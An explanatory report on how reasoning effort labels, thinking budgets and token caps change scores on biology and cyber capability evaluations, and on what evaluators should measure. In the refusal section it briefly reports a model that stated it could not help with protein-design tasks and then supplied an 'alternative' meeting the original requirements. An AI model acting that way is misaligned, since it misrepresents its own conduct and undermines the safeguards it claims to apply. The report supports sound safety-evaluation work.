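# How biology and cyber evaluation scores change with reasoning effort and thinking budgets

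## Reasoning effort, thinking budgets and total token limits

AI developers and government institutes test language models for skills that could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems, and they use the results to decide what safeguards a model needs. Most leading models are now reasoning models, which generate text before answering to break the problem down, try approaches and check them. Developers let users adjust how much of this text a model produces. The setting can change test scores, so two published scores for one model may differ only because the testers chose different settings.

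Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) measured such a difference in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna the 198 graduate-level science questions in the GPQA Diamond benchmark, four times each, and changed only the reasoning setting. The model got 81.8% right at "low" (95% interval 77 to 86) and 90.0% at "xhigh", or extra high (86 to 94). They also ran a sibling model, GPT-5.6-sol, on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 tasks that a model carries out by typing commands at a computer terminal. It solved 76 tasks at high and 73 at xhigh. That drop may mean nothing, because the team ran each task only once per setting, and when they repeated runs on another benchmark, such reversals appeared about as often as chance would produce them. Neither benchmark tests for dangerous skills. Comparisons that change only the reasoning setting are much scarcer for biology and cyber tests.

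Language models read and write text in tokens, each often a word or part of one. Thinking tokens are those a model generates while reasoning, before or between its answers and actions. OpenAI calls them reasoning tokens and says a response usually uses from a few hundred to tens of thousands. Its users pay for them as output but never see them. Thinking tokens also take up room in the context window, which is the most text a model can handle at once.

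### What each control does

Reasoning effort is a setting with ordered labels, typically from low to xhigh or max. According to *Steering thinking*, Anthropic's guide for developers who use its Claude models, the effort value goes into the prompt and acts as "soft guidance", with no guaranteed token count. How a model responds to the label depends on how its developer trained it, and Sun and colleagues collected the training methods that developers have disclosed. OpenAI trained its openly downloadable gpt-oss models to follow effort keywords in the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. Moonshot AI penalised its Kimi K3 model in training for exceeding a token budget set for each problem. Thinking Machines Lab gave its Inkling model a numerical effort value and a penalty per token. These methods work mostly through rewards that depend on length, so they don't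 guarantee that a higher label does better on any particular question.

Researchers disagree about how effort settings affect the amount a model writes. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, found that the gpt-oss models wrote almost the same amount on arithmetic problems at low and high effort, and they interpret the setting as an upper limit that easy problems never approach. Sun and colleagues found that token use rose with effort even on tasks that every setting solved, and they compare effort to a fixed multiplier. The two teams studied different tasks, and one tested mostly newer models than the other, so each description may be right for the tasks and models it was based on.

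A thinking budget caps the number of thinking tokens a model may use in one request. Google's *ThinkingConfig interface* defines it as an upper limit. Qwen3, a model family from Alibaba, enforces its budget by interrupting the reasoning, and the model then has to answer from the reasoning it has done so far. The cap affects the model only if the model reaches it, in which case the cap is called binding. If a model finishes reasoning about a question after 6,000 thinking tokens, raising its budget from 16,000 to 32,000 changes nothing, while lowering it to 4,000 cuts the reasoning short. When a score stays flat between two budgets, either the extra reasoning did not help or the model did no extra reasoning, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

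Most developers also offer a cap on the total output of a call, including both thinking and the visible answer. OpenAI warns that a model may use the entire allowance on reasoning and return no visible answer, and it advises new users to reserve at least 25,000 tokens. Anthropic notes that Claude is more likely to reach the cap at high effort and above. If an evaluation counts unfinished responses as wrong, a tight cap can therefore make higher effort appear to lower scores. Moon (2026), in *The Price of Thinking*, a study of what reasoning settings cost, guarded against this by classifying responses that ran out of tokens separately.

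A total token limit caps all the input, output and thinking tokens used in one attempt at a task. The evaluator's software enforces it at every effort setting. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, maintains an evaluation tool called Inspect. In an example from UK AISI's *setting limits*, a model gets 30 messages to solve a security exercise. When the messages run out, the attempt ends and the software scores whatever output exists, presumably as a failure. A token limit works the same way but counts tokens, and Inspect checks the count each time it calls the model. Each call includes the conversation so far as input, so long reasoning uses up the same allowance as the model's actions.

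### Why "high" differs between developers

Effort labels have no common unit, because each developer's scale is relative to its own models and training. Google's *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* describes its levels as relative guidelines. The scales also differ in their number of levels and their default settings. The table gives examples, mainly from UK AISI's *Reasoning*, the Inspect documentation page on these settings. Kimi K3's labels come from Sun and colleagues.

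| Model | Effort labels (apart from "none") | If the user sets nothing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | medium |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | high |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | medium |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | low, medium, high | medium |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | low, high, max | high |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | low, high, max | max |
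| Mistral Medium 3.5 | high | no thinking |

The effort label "high" is the top setting for Google's models, the middle one for DeepSeek's and the only one for Mistral's. An evaluator who requests medium effort from a DeepSeek model through Inspect gets high, because DeepSeek has no medium setting. DeepSeek's own servers currently run low-effort requests to DeepSeek V4 Pro at high effort, so comparing the two settings there would test the same setting twice. For Claude models from 3.7 to 4.5 and for Gemini 2.5, Inspect converts the label into a thinking budget: 4,096 tokens for low, 10,000 for medium, 16,000 for high, and 32,000 for both xhigh and max. OpenRouter, a service that resells access to many companies' models, sets the budget for models that need one at a fraction of the output cap (80% for high), so raising the cap also raises the thinking budget for the same label.

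A paper that reports "default settings" may be comparing one model at medium effort with another at high. When Moon sent test requests without an effort setting, responses from the three GPT-5.6 models listed medium effort. The documented default for Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable 5 was high. Sources conflict on the older Claude Opus 4.7. UK AISI lists a default in which the model selects its own effort, while Anthropic's developer guide *Effort* gives high.

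Moon's main experiment also shows roughly how much two scores can differ when nothing has changed. It compared Claude Sonnet 5 with effort explicitly set to high and the same model at its default, which Anthropic treats as equivalent. Each setting was tested on 30 competition mathematics problems, with five calls per problem. The model answered correctly in 139 of 150 calls with the explicit setting and 137 with the default, a difference well within the margin of error. The explicit setting did cost about a cent more per call, for unclear reasons, and the interval for that difference excludes zero.

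### From thinking budgets to adaptive thinking

Anthropic's models show the change in controls most clearly, because Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had both the old control and the new one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for that model describes a "hybrid reasoning model". Users could switch between a default mode that answers quickly and an "extended thinking" mode that deliberates first, as with every Claude model since Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Section 1.1.2 of the card introduces effort as a new parameter that governs all tokens, including tool calls and the text the user reads. The number of tokens the model uses still varies with the difficulty of the problem. The accompanying chart plots accuracy against output tokens on a software engineering benchmark, but the section has no equivalent chart for biology or cyber tests.

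According to Anthropic's guide to effort, Opus 4.5 users chose both an effort label and a thinking budget. "High" for this model can therefore mean either a label that affects all of the model's output, as in Anthropic's own interface, or a 16,000-token thinking budget, as in Inspect, which groups Opus 4.5 with the earlier models. A reader who finds "Opus 4.5, high effort" in a results table needs to know which software produced the result.

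Anthropic kept the thinking budget on Opus 4.6 but advised against using it, and removed it from Opus 4.7. Adaptive thinking replaced it. The model now decides for each request whether to reason and for how long, and the effort label raises or lowers its tendency to reason, but no level guarantees any thinking. Anthropic notes that when Claude works with tools, the first request after new user input typically carries most of the reasoning, later ones can skip it even at max effort, and thinking per request tends to shrink as a conversation grows. Claude Opus 4.8 accepts an effort label but does no thinking unless the request also switches adaptive thinking on, so an evaluator could set effort to max and measure a model that never reasoned. Opus 5.5 avoids this problem because its thinking is always on.

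Google also replaced the token-based thinking budget of Gemini 2.5 with effort levels in Gemini 3, and UK AISI now lists the token control as deprecated at both companies. This makes older and newer test results harder to compare. With a thinking budget, evaluators could set the maximum in advance and plot scores against it, but with an effort level they have to record how many thinking tokens the model used and plot scores against that afterwards.

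### Question sets and agent tasks

Biology and cyber evaluations come in two broad forms, and the controls affect each differently. One form is the question set, such as the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which has 322 questions, many with images, on troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses. The model reasons about each question and gives one response, all within a single call. The effort label and the per-call caps therefore almost entirely determine how much it reasons, and a total token limit rarely matters.

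Cyber evaluations rely more on agent tasks, in which a model uses tools over many turns, running a command, reading the output and reasoning about it before running another. A capture-the-flag task is a security exercise in which the model must recover a hidden string, the flag, for example by exploiting a flaw in a program. In the Inspect example with the 30-message limit, the model gets a command line, and the scoring software checks the model's output for the flag. A cyber range is a larger exercise in a simulated network, where an attack takes many steps that each depend on the earlier ones.

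In an agent task, the effort setting applies to every call and affects what the model does as well as how long it reasons. According to Anthropic, Claude makes fewer tool calls at lower effort and combines more operations in each. Sun and colleagues found the same tendency in GPT-5.6-sol on software repair tasks. Among the tasks it solved at every setting, it averaged 14.7 calls at low effort and 28.4 at xhigh. The pattern can reverse when reasoning is switched off. GPT-5.6-luna made 21.5 calls at "none" and 5.4 at low, apparently because it used trial and error in place of reasoning. A higher capture-the-flag score at higher effort could therefore come from better reasoning, more attempts at the problem, or both, and records of the individual runs are needed to distinguish these effects.

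### Elicitation

Elicitation is the choice of prompts, tools and settings meant to bring out what a model can do. Safety evaluators want to measure a model's best performance because they are usually trying to rule out a dangerous capability. Failure on a virology test at low effort is reassuring only if the model would also fail at the settings available to someone with bad intentions, who can select max effort like any other user. If poor elicitation makes a score too low, a developer could release the model with weaker safeguards than it needs.

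Anthropic followed this reasoning when it tested Claude Opus 4.5. It tested several snapshots, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training, including "helpful-only" versions without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. It ran the best-performing snapshots with and without extended thinking, sampled each snapshot several times on agent tasks, and included every score from any snapshot in the final assessment. Many of the dangerous-capability results in the card come from whichever snapshot scored highest. This makes sense as a cautious estimate of what the model can do, though picking the best of several noisy scores raises the result slightly. Readers also can't work out from the highest score alone how much extended thinking contributed, because that requires scores with and without it from the same snapshot.

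The highest effort setting may not give the best performance. In single runs by Sun and colleagues, Kimi K3 solved 80.9% of the Terminal-Bench tasks at high and 73.0% at max, and Anthropic cautions that max can lead to overthinking on some kinds of task. Finding a model's best setting means trying several, preferably more than once each, which is expensive. Sun and colleagues did not test any OpenAI or Anthropic models at max because of the price.

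## How many thinking tokens models use at each setting

Because a flat score can hide a setting that changed nothing, an evaluator has to measure how much the model reasoned at each setting. Psychologists call this kind of step a "manipulation check". Before interpreting a result, the experimenter confirms that the treatment changed what it was supposed to change. Hu and Wang ran such a check on the gpt-oss models, because they wanted to know whether effort affects how closely the length of a model's reasoning matches the time people need for the same problems. For each model and task they calculated a ratio:

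ratio = mean thinking tokens at high effort ÷ mean thinking tokens at low effort

On arithmetic, the ratio was about 1.0 for both models, so a flat result there could not show what more reasoning would do. The label had a larger effect on two tasks where the models already reasoned at length, logical consistency and relations between items, but even this effect was small compared with the differences between tasks.

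The other studies in this section also measured what models did at different settings, on subjects such as mathematics, general multiple-choice questions and robot programming. None of them tests dangerous biology or cyber skills. They show how the controls behave, but score gains may not be the same size on a virology test or a capture-the-flag task.

### Thinking budgets that go mostly unused

In *ReasonLab*, Preet, Lin and Patel (2026) compared thinking budgets on ten sets of multiple-choice questions, two of them medical. They tested four models with budgets of 1,024 tokens ("low") and 8,192 tokens ("medium"), and with reasoning off where possible. The limit for the visible answer stayed at 4,096 tokens throughout. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points.

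| Model | Reasoning off to medium | Low to medium |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +12.74 | +0.57 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +2.10 | +2.10 |
| GPT-5 | no clean comparison | +0.48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | no "off" setting | +2.02 |

Preet and colleagues found in the logs that GPT-5 still reasoned on 18.2% of questions when reasoning was set to "off", using an average of 1,369 thinking tokens on each of those. Without a clean comparison, they left out its apparent gain of 16.86 points. They counted the gains for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4 only after confirming that both models produced no thinking tokens when reasoning was off.

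At medium, the four models averaged between 590 thinking tokens per question (GPT-5.4) and 1,611 (Gemini 2.5 Pro), or 7% to 20% of their 8,192-token budget. Preet and colleagues conclude that the cap did not limit the models, so raising it can't be expected to help. This is a good reason to expect little benefit from larger budgets on these questions, although the team did not test these four models at its "high" budget of 24,576 tokens.

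The models did reason more at medium than at low, by 342 to 788 tokens per question, so unused budget is a weaker explanation for the small gains between those settings. Gemini 2.5 Pro must have averaged at least 823 tokens at low, about 80% of that budget, so the cap probably limited its reasoning on some questions. The extra reasoning at medium added at most about two points. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 406 tokens at low and scored 68.11%, the same as with reasoning off.

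Even much larger differences in budget can leave the amount of reasoning unchanged. In *TimeStampEval* (2025), a test of finding passages in timestamped text, Gemini 2.5 Flash typically used 600 to 850 thinking tokens whether its budget was 1,000 or 20,000, and its accuracy did not noticeably change. The paper interprets this as the model settling on an optimal reasoning length, but the results don't establish that the length was optimal. Accuracy was already close to its maximum, so longer reasoning could have improved it only slightly.

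Requesting a limit on reasoning in the prompt is even less reliable. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a test of Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems. The model used 433 thinking tokens when asked to stay under 256, and 735 when the limit was 1,024. Quadrupling the requested limit therefore increased reasoning only 1.7-fold, and accuracy stayed flat. These limits were only requests, unlike the enforced Qwen3 budget, which interrupts the model's reasoning.

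### The same model under two labels

An unused thinking budget is easier to overlook in agent tasks, because a session can contain a lot of thinking even when each request contains little. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents that wrote programs to control simulated robots. An agent wrote a program, received a report on how the robot performed, and revised the program over two rounds. The team ran Claude Opus 5 with thinking budgets of 32,000 and 4,000 tokens per request, 25 times each.

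Opus 5 did nearly the same amount of thinking under both budgets. It used a median of 420 thinking tokens per turn under the larger budget and 387 under the smaller one, roughly 1% and 10% of the respective caps. The median total for writing the first program was 17,800 tokens under the larger budget and 18,600 under the smaller one. In the feedback rounds, the medians were 21,200 and 15,400, respectively. Chen and colleagues call the sessions indistinguishable and treat the results as samples of one model rather than a comparison of effort levels.

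That explanation appears in an appendix, but the main results table still labels the two rows "high" and "low". The first programs succeeded 41% of the time in the "high" row and 57% in the "low" row. After two rounds of feedback, the success rates were 81% and 74%. Since the model reasoned by about the same amount in both rows, the gaps are better understood as a sign of how much scores vary between sets of runs on these tasks. Someone who saw only the table might instead conclude that more reasoning hurts the first attempt and helps the model learn from feedback.

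The labels are also misleading because Claude Code, the program that ran the agent, has its own effort setting, which the researchers didn't change. The logs recorded this setting for about one session in eight in these two rows, and it was xhigh in all of those sessions, including the ones in the row labelled "low". The budgets may also have had no effect. Anthropic had already removed the thinking budget from Opus 4.7, an earlier model, so Opus 5 may not have used the number it received. The token counts fit that explanation as well as they fit a cap that the model never reached.

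### When the cap does bind

A token cap that cuts responses short can lower a score even when the model reasons well. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which Qwen3-8B attempted all 1,319 GSM8K test problems under a cap that covered both thinking and the answer. At 256 tokens, the model scored 87.5% with thinking off and 18.0% with thinking on. The cap cut off 98.6% of the responses that used thinking, and the rest were all correct. With thinking on, the model caught up only when the cap reached 2,048 tokens.

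With a cap of 512 tokens, 37.4% of the responses with thinking finished. Of those, 99.0% were correct, compared with 31.8% of the responses that were cut off. The paper attributes most of the loss in accuracy to truncation, which fits these figures. But the finished responses probably came from easier problems, so 99.0% overstates what the model would have scored on the rest with more tokens.

A more direct test is to raise the cap and rerun the same model. Dai and Fan (2026) did this in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, which measures how long a string of identical items a model can count. They compared 77 models with reasoning on and off, including only pairs in which they had verified that switching it off worked. The median pair used 224 times as many output tokens with reasoning on, but the median change in counting ability was zero. Sixteen of the models had used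 up their output cap while reasoning, so the cap might explain the flat result.

Dai and Fan reran those sixteen with four times the cap. The typical rerun model could then count about a dozen more items, but the median difference across all 77 pairs rose only from zero to one item. Ten of the reruns still gave only a bound on the model's ability, so the check was incomplete. Even so, this is much stronger evidence of a plateau than an unchanged score under an unused budget, because reasoning increased enormously and raising the cap made little difference to the overall result.

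Raising effort can also make a model hit a different cap, the limit on steps. In *CLASHarness* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 13.5% at low effort and 3.0% at high. At high effort it fell into repetitive reasoning loops and reached the 20-step limit in 91.9% of its failed rounds. Of the ten models compared, five improved at high effort and four showed no significant change.

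### How effort labels change the amount of reasoning

Effort labels often come with no token cap to compare against, so the main evidence that a label had an effect is the number of tokens the model used. Sun and colleagues found that, on tasks a model solved at every effort level, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest.

*CaveBench* (2026), a physical-reasoning benchmark, includes one model whose token use grew steadily and another whose use levelled off. Each model tried to reconstruct 200 sequences of six events. The table gives each model's mean thinking tokens and the share of sequences it got fully right in its first response.

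| Model | Effort | Mean thinking tokens | Sequences fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | low | 472 | 59.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | medium | 1,218 | 67.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | high | 3,287 | 73.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | low | 1,786 | 14.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | medium | 5,280 | 20.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | high | 5,773 | 6.0% |

For GPT-6.1 Sol, each step up in setting multiplied the number of thinking tokens by about 2.6 or 2.7, and the score rose each time. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, moving from medium to high increased average thinking tokens by only 9%, while the number of correct sequences fell from 41 to 12. Such a small increase is unlikely to explain the fall. The label may have changed the model's behaviour in some other way, but the averages do not show how.

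Models also differ in how many thinking tokens they use at their top setting. In *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026), a study of how models interpret context-dependent words such as "this" and "here", Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 1,076 thinking tokens per trial at max, while GPT-5.2 averaged 7,611 at xhigh. The study also found that mean thinking tokens never fell as effort rose.

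With adaptive thinking, a model can skip thinking entirely. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, Won, Jang and Kim (2026) gave 18 two-option dilemmas to Claude Opus 5 and required a single letter as the answer. They repeated each dilemma 40 times at every effort level, for 720 answers per level, and counted how many involved any thinking.

| Effort | Answers with any thinking |
|---|---|
| low | 0% |
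| medium | 0% |
| high | 3.3% |
| xhigh | 11.2% |
| max | 21.8% |

On this test, the model did not think at either low or medium effort, so comparing those two settings does not show the effect of thinking. Even at max, almost four in five answers came without any thinking. The model's choices hardly changed across the five levels. Won and colleagues note that their experiment raised the chance that the model would think, and they do not claim that it thought for longer once it started. Because the dilemmas have no correct answers, the sweep also cannot show whether thinking would have improved accuracy.

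The rate depends heavily on the test conditions. In another experiment at max effort, the same model thought on 68.3% of its answers. That experiment used Korean prompts instead of English ones and explicitly switched thinking on, so either change could explain the difference. Claude Opus 4.8 showed the opposite language pattern, as it thought on 78% of English answers and 21% of Korean ones under the same reasoning settings. A model that thinks on one test at max effort therefore may not think on another.

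### Three numbers to check

A reader comparing scores at two settings can look for three numbers, each reported separately for each setting.

The mean number of thinking tokens at each setting shows whether the setting changed the amount of reasoning. If the means are almost equal, a flat score can't show whether longer reasoning helps, and a difference in scores needs another explanation. For models with adaptive thinking, the share of answers with any thinking is also useful, because a mean of 200 tokens could come from a model that thinks briefly on every question or from one that thinks for 1,000 tokens on a fifth of the questions and not at all on the rest.

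The share of the cap used is the mean number of thinking tokens divided by the thinking budget. A share of 10% suggests that a larger budget would change little, but a few hard questions may still have reached the cap, and those may matter most in a dangerous-capability test. For an agent task, the relevant mean is per request, because the budget applies to each request and a session's total can be many times the budget.

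The share of answers cut off shows how often the model reached the token cap. If that share is high, the score partly reflects the cap, and the evaluator should rerun the affected questions with a higher one. For agent evaluations, the evaluator also needs the share of attempts that ended at a limit on steps or total tokens. A flat score is good evidence that longer reasoning did not help only if the model clearly did more thinking at the higher setting and few answers were cut off at either setting.

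## Biology question and protocol tests at different reasoning settings

Two published studies tested the same models at several reasoning settings on biology tasks, and in both, scores were mostly higher at higher settings. One used questions about laboratory work, and the other used problems in analysing genetic and medical data. Neither was designed to measure skills that could help someone make a biological weapon. Other tests, including the VCT, are closer to that concern, but the published scores described below come from one setting per model.

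### Laboratory questions at low and high settings

*Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared low and high reasoning settings on ten science benchmarks, including LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical biology research. It used LAB-Bench's three tasks on DNA cloning, laboratory protocols and biological sequences, and dropped those that require images or looking things up in papers. The OpenAI models ran at low and high effort. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had a thinking budget of 1,024 tokens at "low" and no set thinking budget at "high". The last column of the table covers all ten benchmarks.

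| Model | LAB-Bench, low | LAB-Bench, high | Change in points | Cost per question, high ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.6% | 74.4% | +7.8 | 4.3 |
| o4-mini | 59.7% | 63.7% | +4.0 | 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53.4% | 57.2% | +3.8 | 4.1 |
| o3 | 70.5% | 74.2% | +3.7 | 3.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.9% | 64.4% | +2.5 | 11.7 |
| o3-mini | 56.9% | 59.2% | +2.3 | 7.9 |

The costs suggest that the settings changed how much the models reasoned. Truncation probably didn't distort the scores, because the team allowed 64,000 tokens per response and found that no model tended to write more than 20,000. The table has no margins of error, so a gain of two or three points for one model could be noise. But all six models improved, which would happen by chance only about one time in 64 if the setting made no difference.

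Larger increases in cost did not always bring larger gains. Gemini 2.5 Pro cost almost twelve times as much at the high setting and gained 2.5 points, while GPT-5 cost about four times as much and gained 7.8. The setting also affects how the models compare. GPT-5 trailed o3 by 3.9 points at low effort and led it by 0.2 at high effort, so testing both only at low effort would have made o3 look clearly better at these questions.

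Li and colleagues average the three tasks with equal weight and don't give separate scores, so the gain could come from cloning, protocols, sequences or all three.

### Data analysis problems at every effort level

In *GeneBench-Pro*, Li and Ho (2026) tested more settings on a harder kind of biology work. For each of the benchmark's 129 problems in genetics and related fields, an AI agent receives data files and a question, and must work out the analysis by writing and running code. In one published problem, the agent gets five tables of genetic screening data and estimates the risk that remains after a negative test. Li and Ho estimate that a typical problem would take a human expert 10 to 40 hours. An attempt passes only if every graded part of the answer is right.

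The table gives the average pass rate and, for the two OpenAI models, the average number of tokens per attempt. The token counts include both reasoning and final responses.

| Effort | GPT-5.6 Sol | Tokens | GPT-5.6 Luna | Tokens | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3.7% | 1,400 | 0.8% | 975 | not tested |
| low | 14.4% | 5,600 | 2.3% | 3,600 | 4.3% |
| medium | 22.5% | 14,400 | 4.7% | 15,600 | 4.3% |
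| high | 24.4% | 19,500 | 8.0% | 32,300 | 9.0% |
| xhigh | 26.8% | 25,700 | 10.8% | 53,100 | 10.1% |
| max | 28.7% | 33,200 | 16.5% | 118,200 | 16.0% |

Li and Ho ran each OpenAI model ten times per problem and Claude five times. They also tested four other OpenAI models (GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra) across effort settings. For all six models, the pass rate and the token count rose with each increase in effort. This is the clearest published evidence that higher effort raises scores on biology tasks, though both work at OpenAI and most of the evidence comes from its models.

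The differences between individual settings are less certain. The 95% interval for GPT-5.6 Sol runs from 16.9% to 28.4% at medium and from 22.5% to 35.1% at max. These intervals overlap, but overlap is a weak test of whether the scores differ, because much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of problems, which is the same at both settings. Sun and colleagues make this point about their own intervals and note that comparing settings task by task is more sensitive.

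Sol gained 18.8 points from none to medium, using 13,000 more tokens, but only 6.2 points from medium to max, using almost 19,000 more. Luna's largest gain, 5.7 points, came at the last step, from xhigh to max, where its token use more than doubled. Li and Ho excluded attempts that ended in technical errors, but this removed only about 4% of Luna's attempts at max, too few to explain the gain.

More reasoning did not make up for a weaker model. Luna at max effort scored about the same as Sol at low effort but used 21 times as many tokens. Even at max effort, Sol failed all ten attempts on 59 of the 129 problems.

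The Claude results are harder to interpret because Li and Ho had no comparable token counts for models from other developers. Opus 4.8 scored the same at the low and medium settings, but it may have done little or no extra thinking at medium.

Because these are agent tasks, higher effort could also have led the models to run more analyses and check more of the data. The models had no internet access, so the gains did not come from looking up answers online.

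### Virology and rare expert knowledge at one setting

SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that maintains the VCT, tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 in April 2026. It ran the model on its four question sets only at xhigh. GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% ± 0.3 on the VCT, the highest score SecureBio had recorded, and outperformed every human expert who had taken the test. It also scored 56.2% on a test of molecular biology methods and 64.7% on a test about working with selected human pathogens.

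These scores don't show how much xhigh effort contributed. GPT-5.5 might score 51% or 35% on the VCT at low effort, and a low-effort test would seriously understate its ability only if it scored 35%.

SecureBio ran the VCT at least ten times per model, and the margin of 0.3 points suggests that the average score varies little between sets of runs. Repeating the test this way at low and medium effort would therefore probably reveal even a difference of a couple of points.

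SecureBio's results on World Class Biology, a set of 96 open-answer questions on knowledge that only a few experts have, come closer to a comparison of reasoning levels. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 63.2% ± 3.8 and GPT-5.2 scored 56.2% ± 0.8, counting only the questions each model answered. If Pro is the same model with more reasoning, the gap suggests that reasoning helps even on rare knowledge. But the two are separate products that may differ in other ways, and the margin on the Pro score is almost five times as wide. GPT-5.2 Pro also did better on GeneBench-Pro, passing 8.5% of attempts compared with 4.9% for GPT-5.2 at xhigh. Li and Ho list their Pro results separately from the effort levels, and the same caution applies to this comparison.

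### How refusals affect a score

Models often refuse biology questions that look dangerous, and evaluators have to decide how to count the refusals. A raw score usually treats a refusal as a wrong answer. A refusal-corrected score leaves out the refused questions:

refusal-corrected score = correct answers ÷ questions the model did not refuse

If refused questions earn no credit, the two are related as follows:

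raw score = refusal-corrected score × (1 − share of questions refused)

Suppose a model correctly answers 60% of the questions it doesn't refuse at every effort level, but refuses 5% of questions at low effort and 20% at high effort. Its raw score falls from 57% to 48%, although it knows just as much biology. If higher effort made the model refuse less often, its raw score would rise, again without any change in what it knows. Either change is plausible, because longer reasoning gives a model more opportunity to notice that a question is risky or to conclude that it is legitimate. We can't tell from SecureBio's results which happens, because they come from one setting.

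Counting refusals as wrong answers can reverse a ranking. GPT-5.2 refused about 16% of the World Class Biology questions and scored 56.2% on the rest, so counting its refusals as wrong would reduce its score to about 47%. GPT-5.5 refused only 4.9% and scored 53.2% on the rest, so it answered more questions correctly overall. Refusals don't affect the 52.0% on the VCT, because SecureBio had access to a version without the usual biology content filter and observed no refusals.

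Refusal-corrected scores can also be biased, because the refused questions may be harder or easier than the rest. Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of the human pathogen questions, so its high corrected score is based on fewer than 10% of them. To compare two effort levels fairly, an evaluator could report the refusal rate at each and score only the questions that the model answered at both.

Some responses also contain both a refusal and a useful answer. In SecureBio's agent tasks on protein design, GPT-5.5 sometimes stated that it could not help and then offered an "alternative" that met the requirements of the original task. On one task, every run contained a refusal, yet the model still earned some credit. A corrected score that discards those runs would leave out help that the model gave.

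Refusals can affect scores on general science tests too. Sun and colleagues counted refusals on GPQA as wrong answers, so the score difference they found between low and xhigh effort would include any difference in how often the model's provider blocked a question.

### Wet-lab protocols at maximum reasoning

*BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models adapt laboratory procedures. Its 149 tasks are based on differences between published protocols and versions that scientists had modified for their own experiments. A model receives a protocol and a scientist's question about changing it, and another model grades the free-text answer against weighted criteria.

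The team ran all nine models at their highest reasoning setting, which was max for seven of them and high for Gemini 3.6 Flash and Grok 4.5. Claude Opus 5 scored 59.2%, and the others scored between 34.1% and 47.1%. There are no runs at lower settings to compare these scores with.

The token counts don't isolate reasoning either, because every model could search the web. A model with a high count may have thought for a long time or read many pages. Sivakumar and colleagues report that models searched frequently at these settings, which increased both the text they read and the text they wrote. Grok 4.5 read the most, probably because it ran so many searches. Rerunning the benchmark at low effort wouldn't be enough to separate reasoning from search, since models tend to use tools less at lower effort. An evaluator would also need to run each setting without search, or give the model the same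 documents every time.

The benchmark gives zero to refusals and to answers in the wrong format. GLM 5.2 misformatted 12.1% of its answers and scored 36.9%, but it would have scored about 42% if only valid answers were counted. If formatting errors become more or less common as effort rises, they will distort a comparison of effort settings in the same way as refusals.

Second, the choice of grader can matter as much as the reasoning setting. When Claude Opus 5 regraded 20 of the tasks that GPT-5.6 Terra had graded, the average score rose by 5.7 points. Five of the six models gained less than that from higher effort on LAB-Bench.

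Repeated attempts are another way to use more computing power. Claude Opus 5 averaged 59.2% on a single attempt, but its best answer out of ten averaged 75.3%. The higher figure is an upper bound because it assumes the user can recognise the best answer. The number of attempts also affected the ranking. GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 were statistically tied on one attempt, but Kimi K3 was clearly ahead on the best of ten because its answers varied more.

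### Which biology questions should benefit from reasoning

A reasonable hypothesis is that longer reasoning helps most when a model has to combine several facts or steps, as in planning a cloning experiment, calculating a concentration or diagnosing why an experiment failed. It should help least when the answer depends on one rare fact, because a model can't work out an arbitrary detail it never learned.

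Longer reasoning could substantially raise the pass rate on a long task even if it makes a model only somewhat more accurate at each step. GeneBench-Pro problems have a median of six decision points where a wrong choice spoils the answer. If a model got each one right 80% of the time, independently of the others, it would solve about 26% of problems with six decision points. At 90% per step, it would solve about 53%.

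Li and colleagues provide more direct evidence on calculation. Across their ten science benchmarks, higher settings improved scores more on questions involving mathematics than on other questions. They also collected the 1,260 questions that o3-mini or o4-mini got wrong at low effort and right at high effort. GPT-5, which wasn't used to select these questions, gained 12.2 points on them from higher effort, compared with 3.0 across the full set. Higher effort therefore seems to help different models on some of the same questions. Li and colleagues don't report these results separately for biology.

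Two small models scored about nine points higher on LAB-Bench when Li and colleagues gave them relevant facts taken from a stronger model's reasoning. Training the same models to reason at length on mathematics and science raised their scores by only one to three points. Missing knowledge seems to have held these models back more than poor reasoning, although the supplied facts may also have hinted at how to solve the questions.

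A second experiment suggests that reasoning can help a model retrieve facts it already has. The team trained a small model to reason, using only mathematics problems, then collected the facts it mentioned while answering general science questions. Giving those facts to the original model raised its score from 59.0% to 63.7%. The original model did about as well as the trained one when asked about the facts directly, so it already had many of them but had not retrieved them when they were needed. The experiment compared different training rather than different effort settings, so it only suggests that higher effort would have the same effect.

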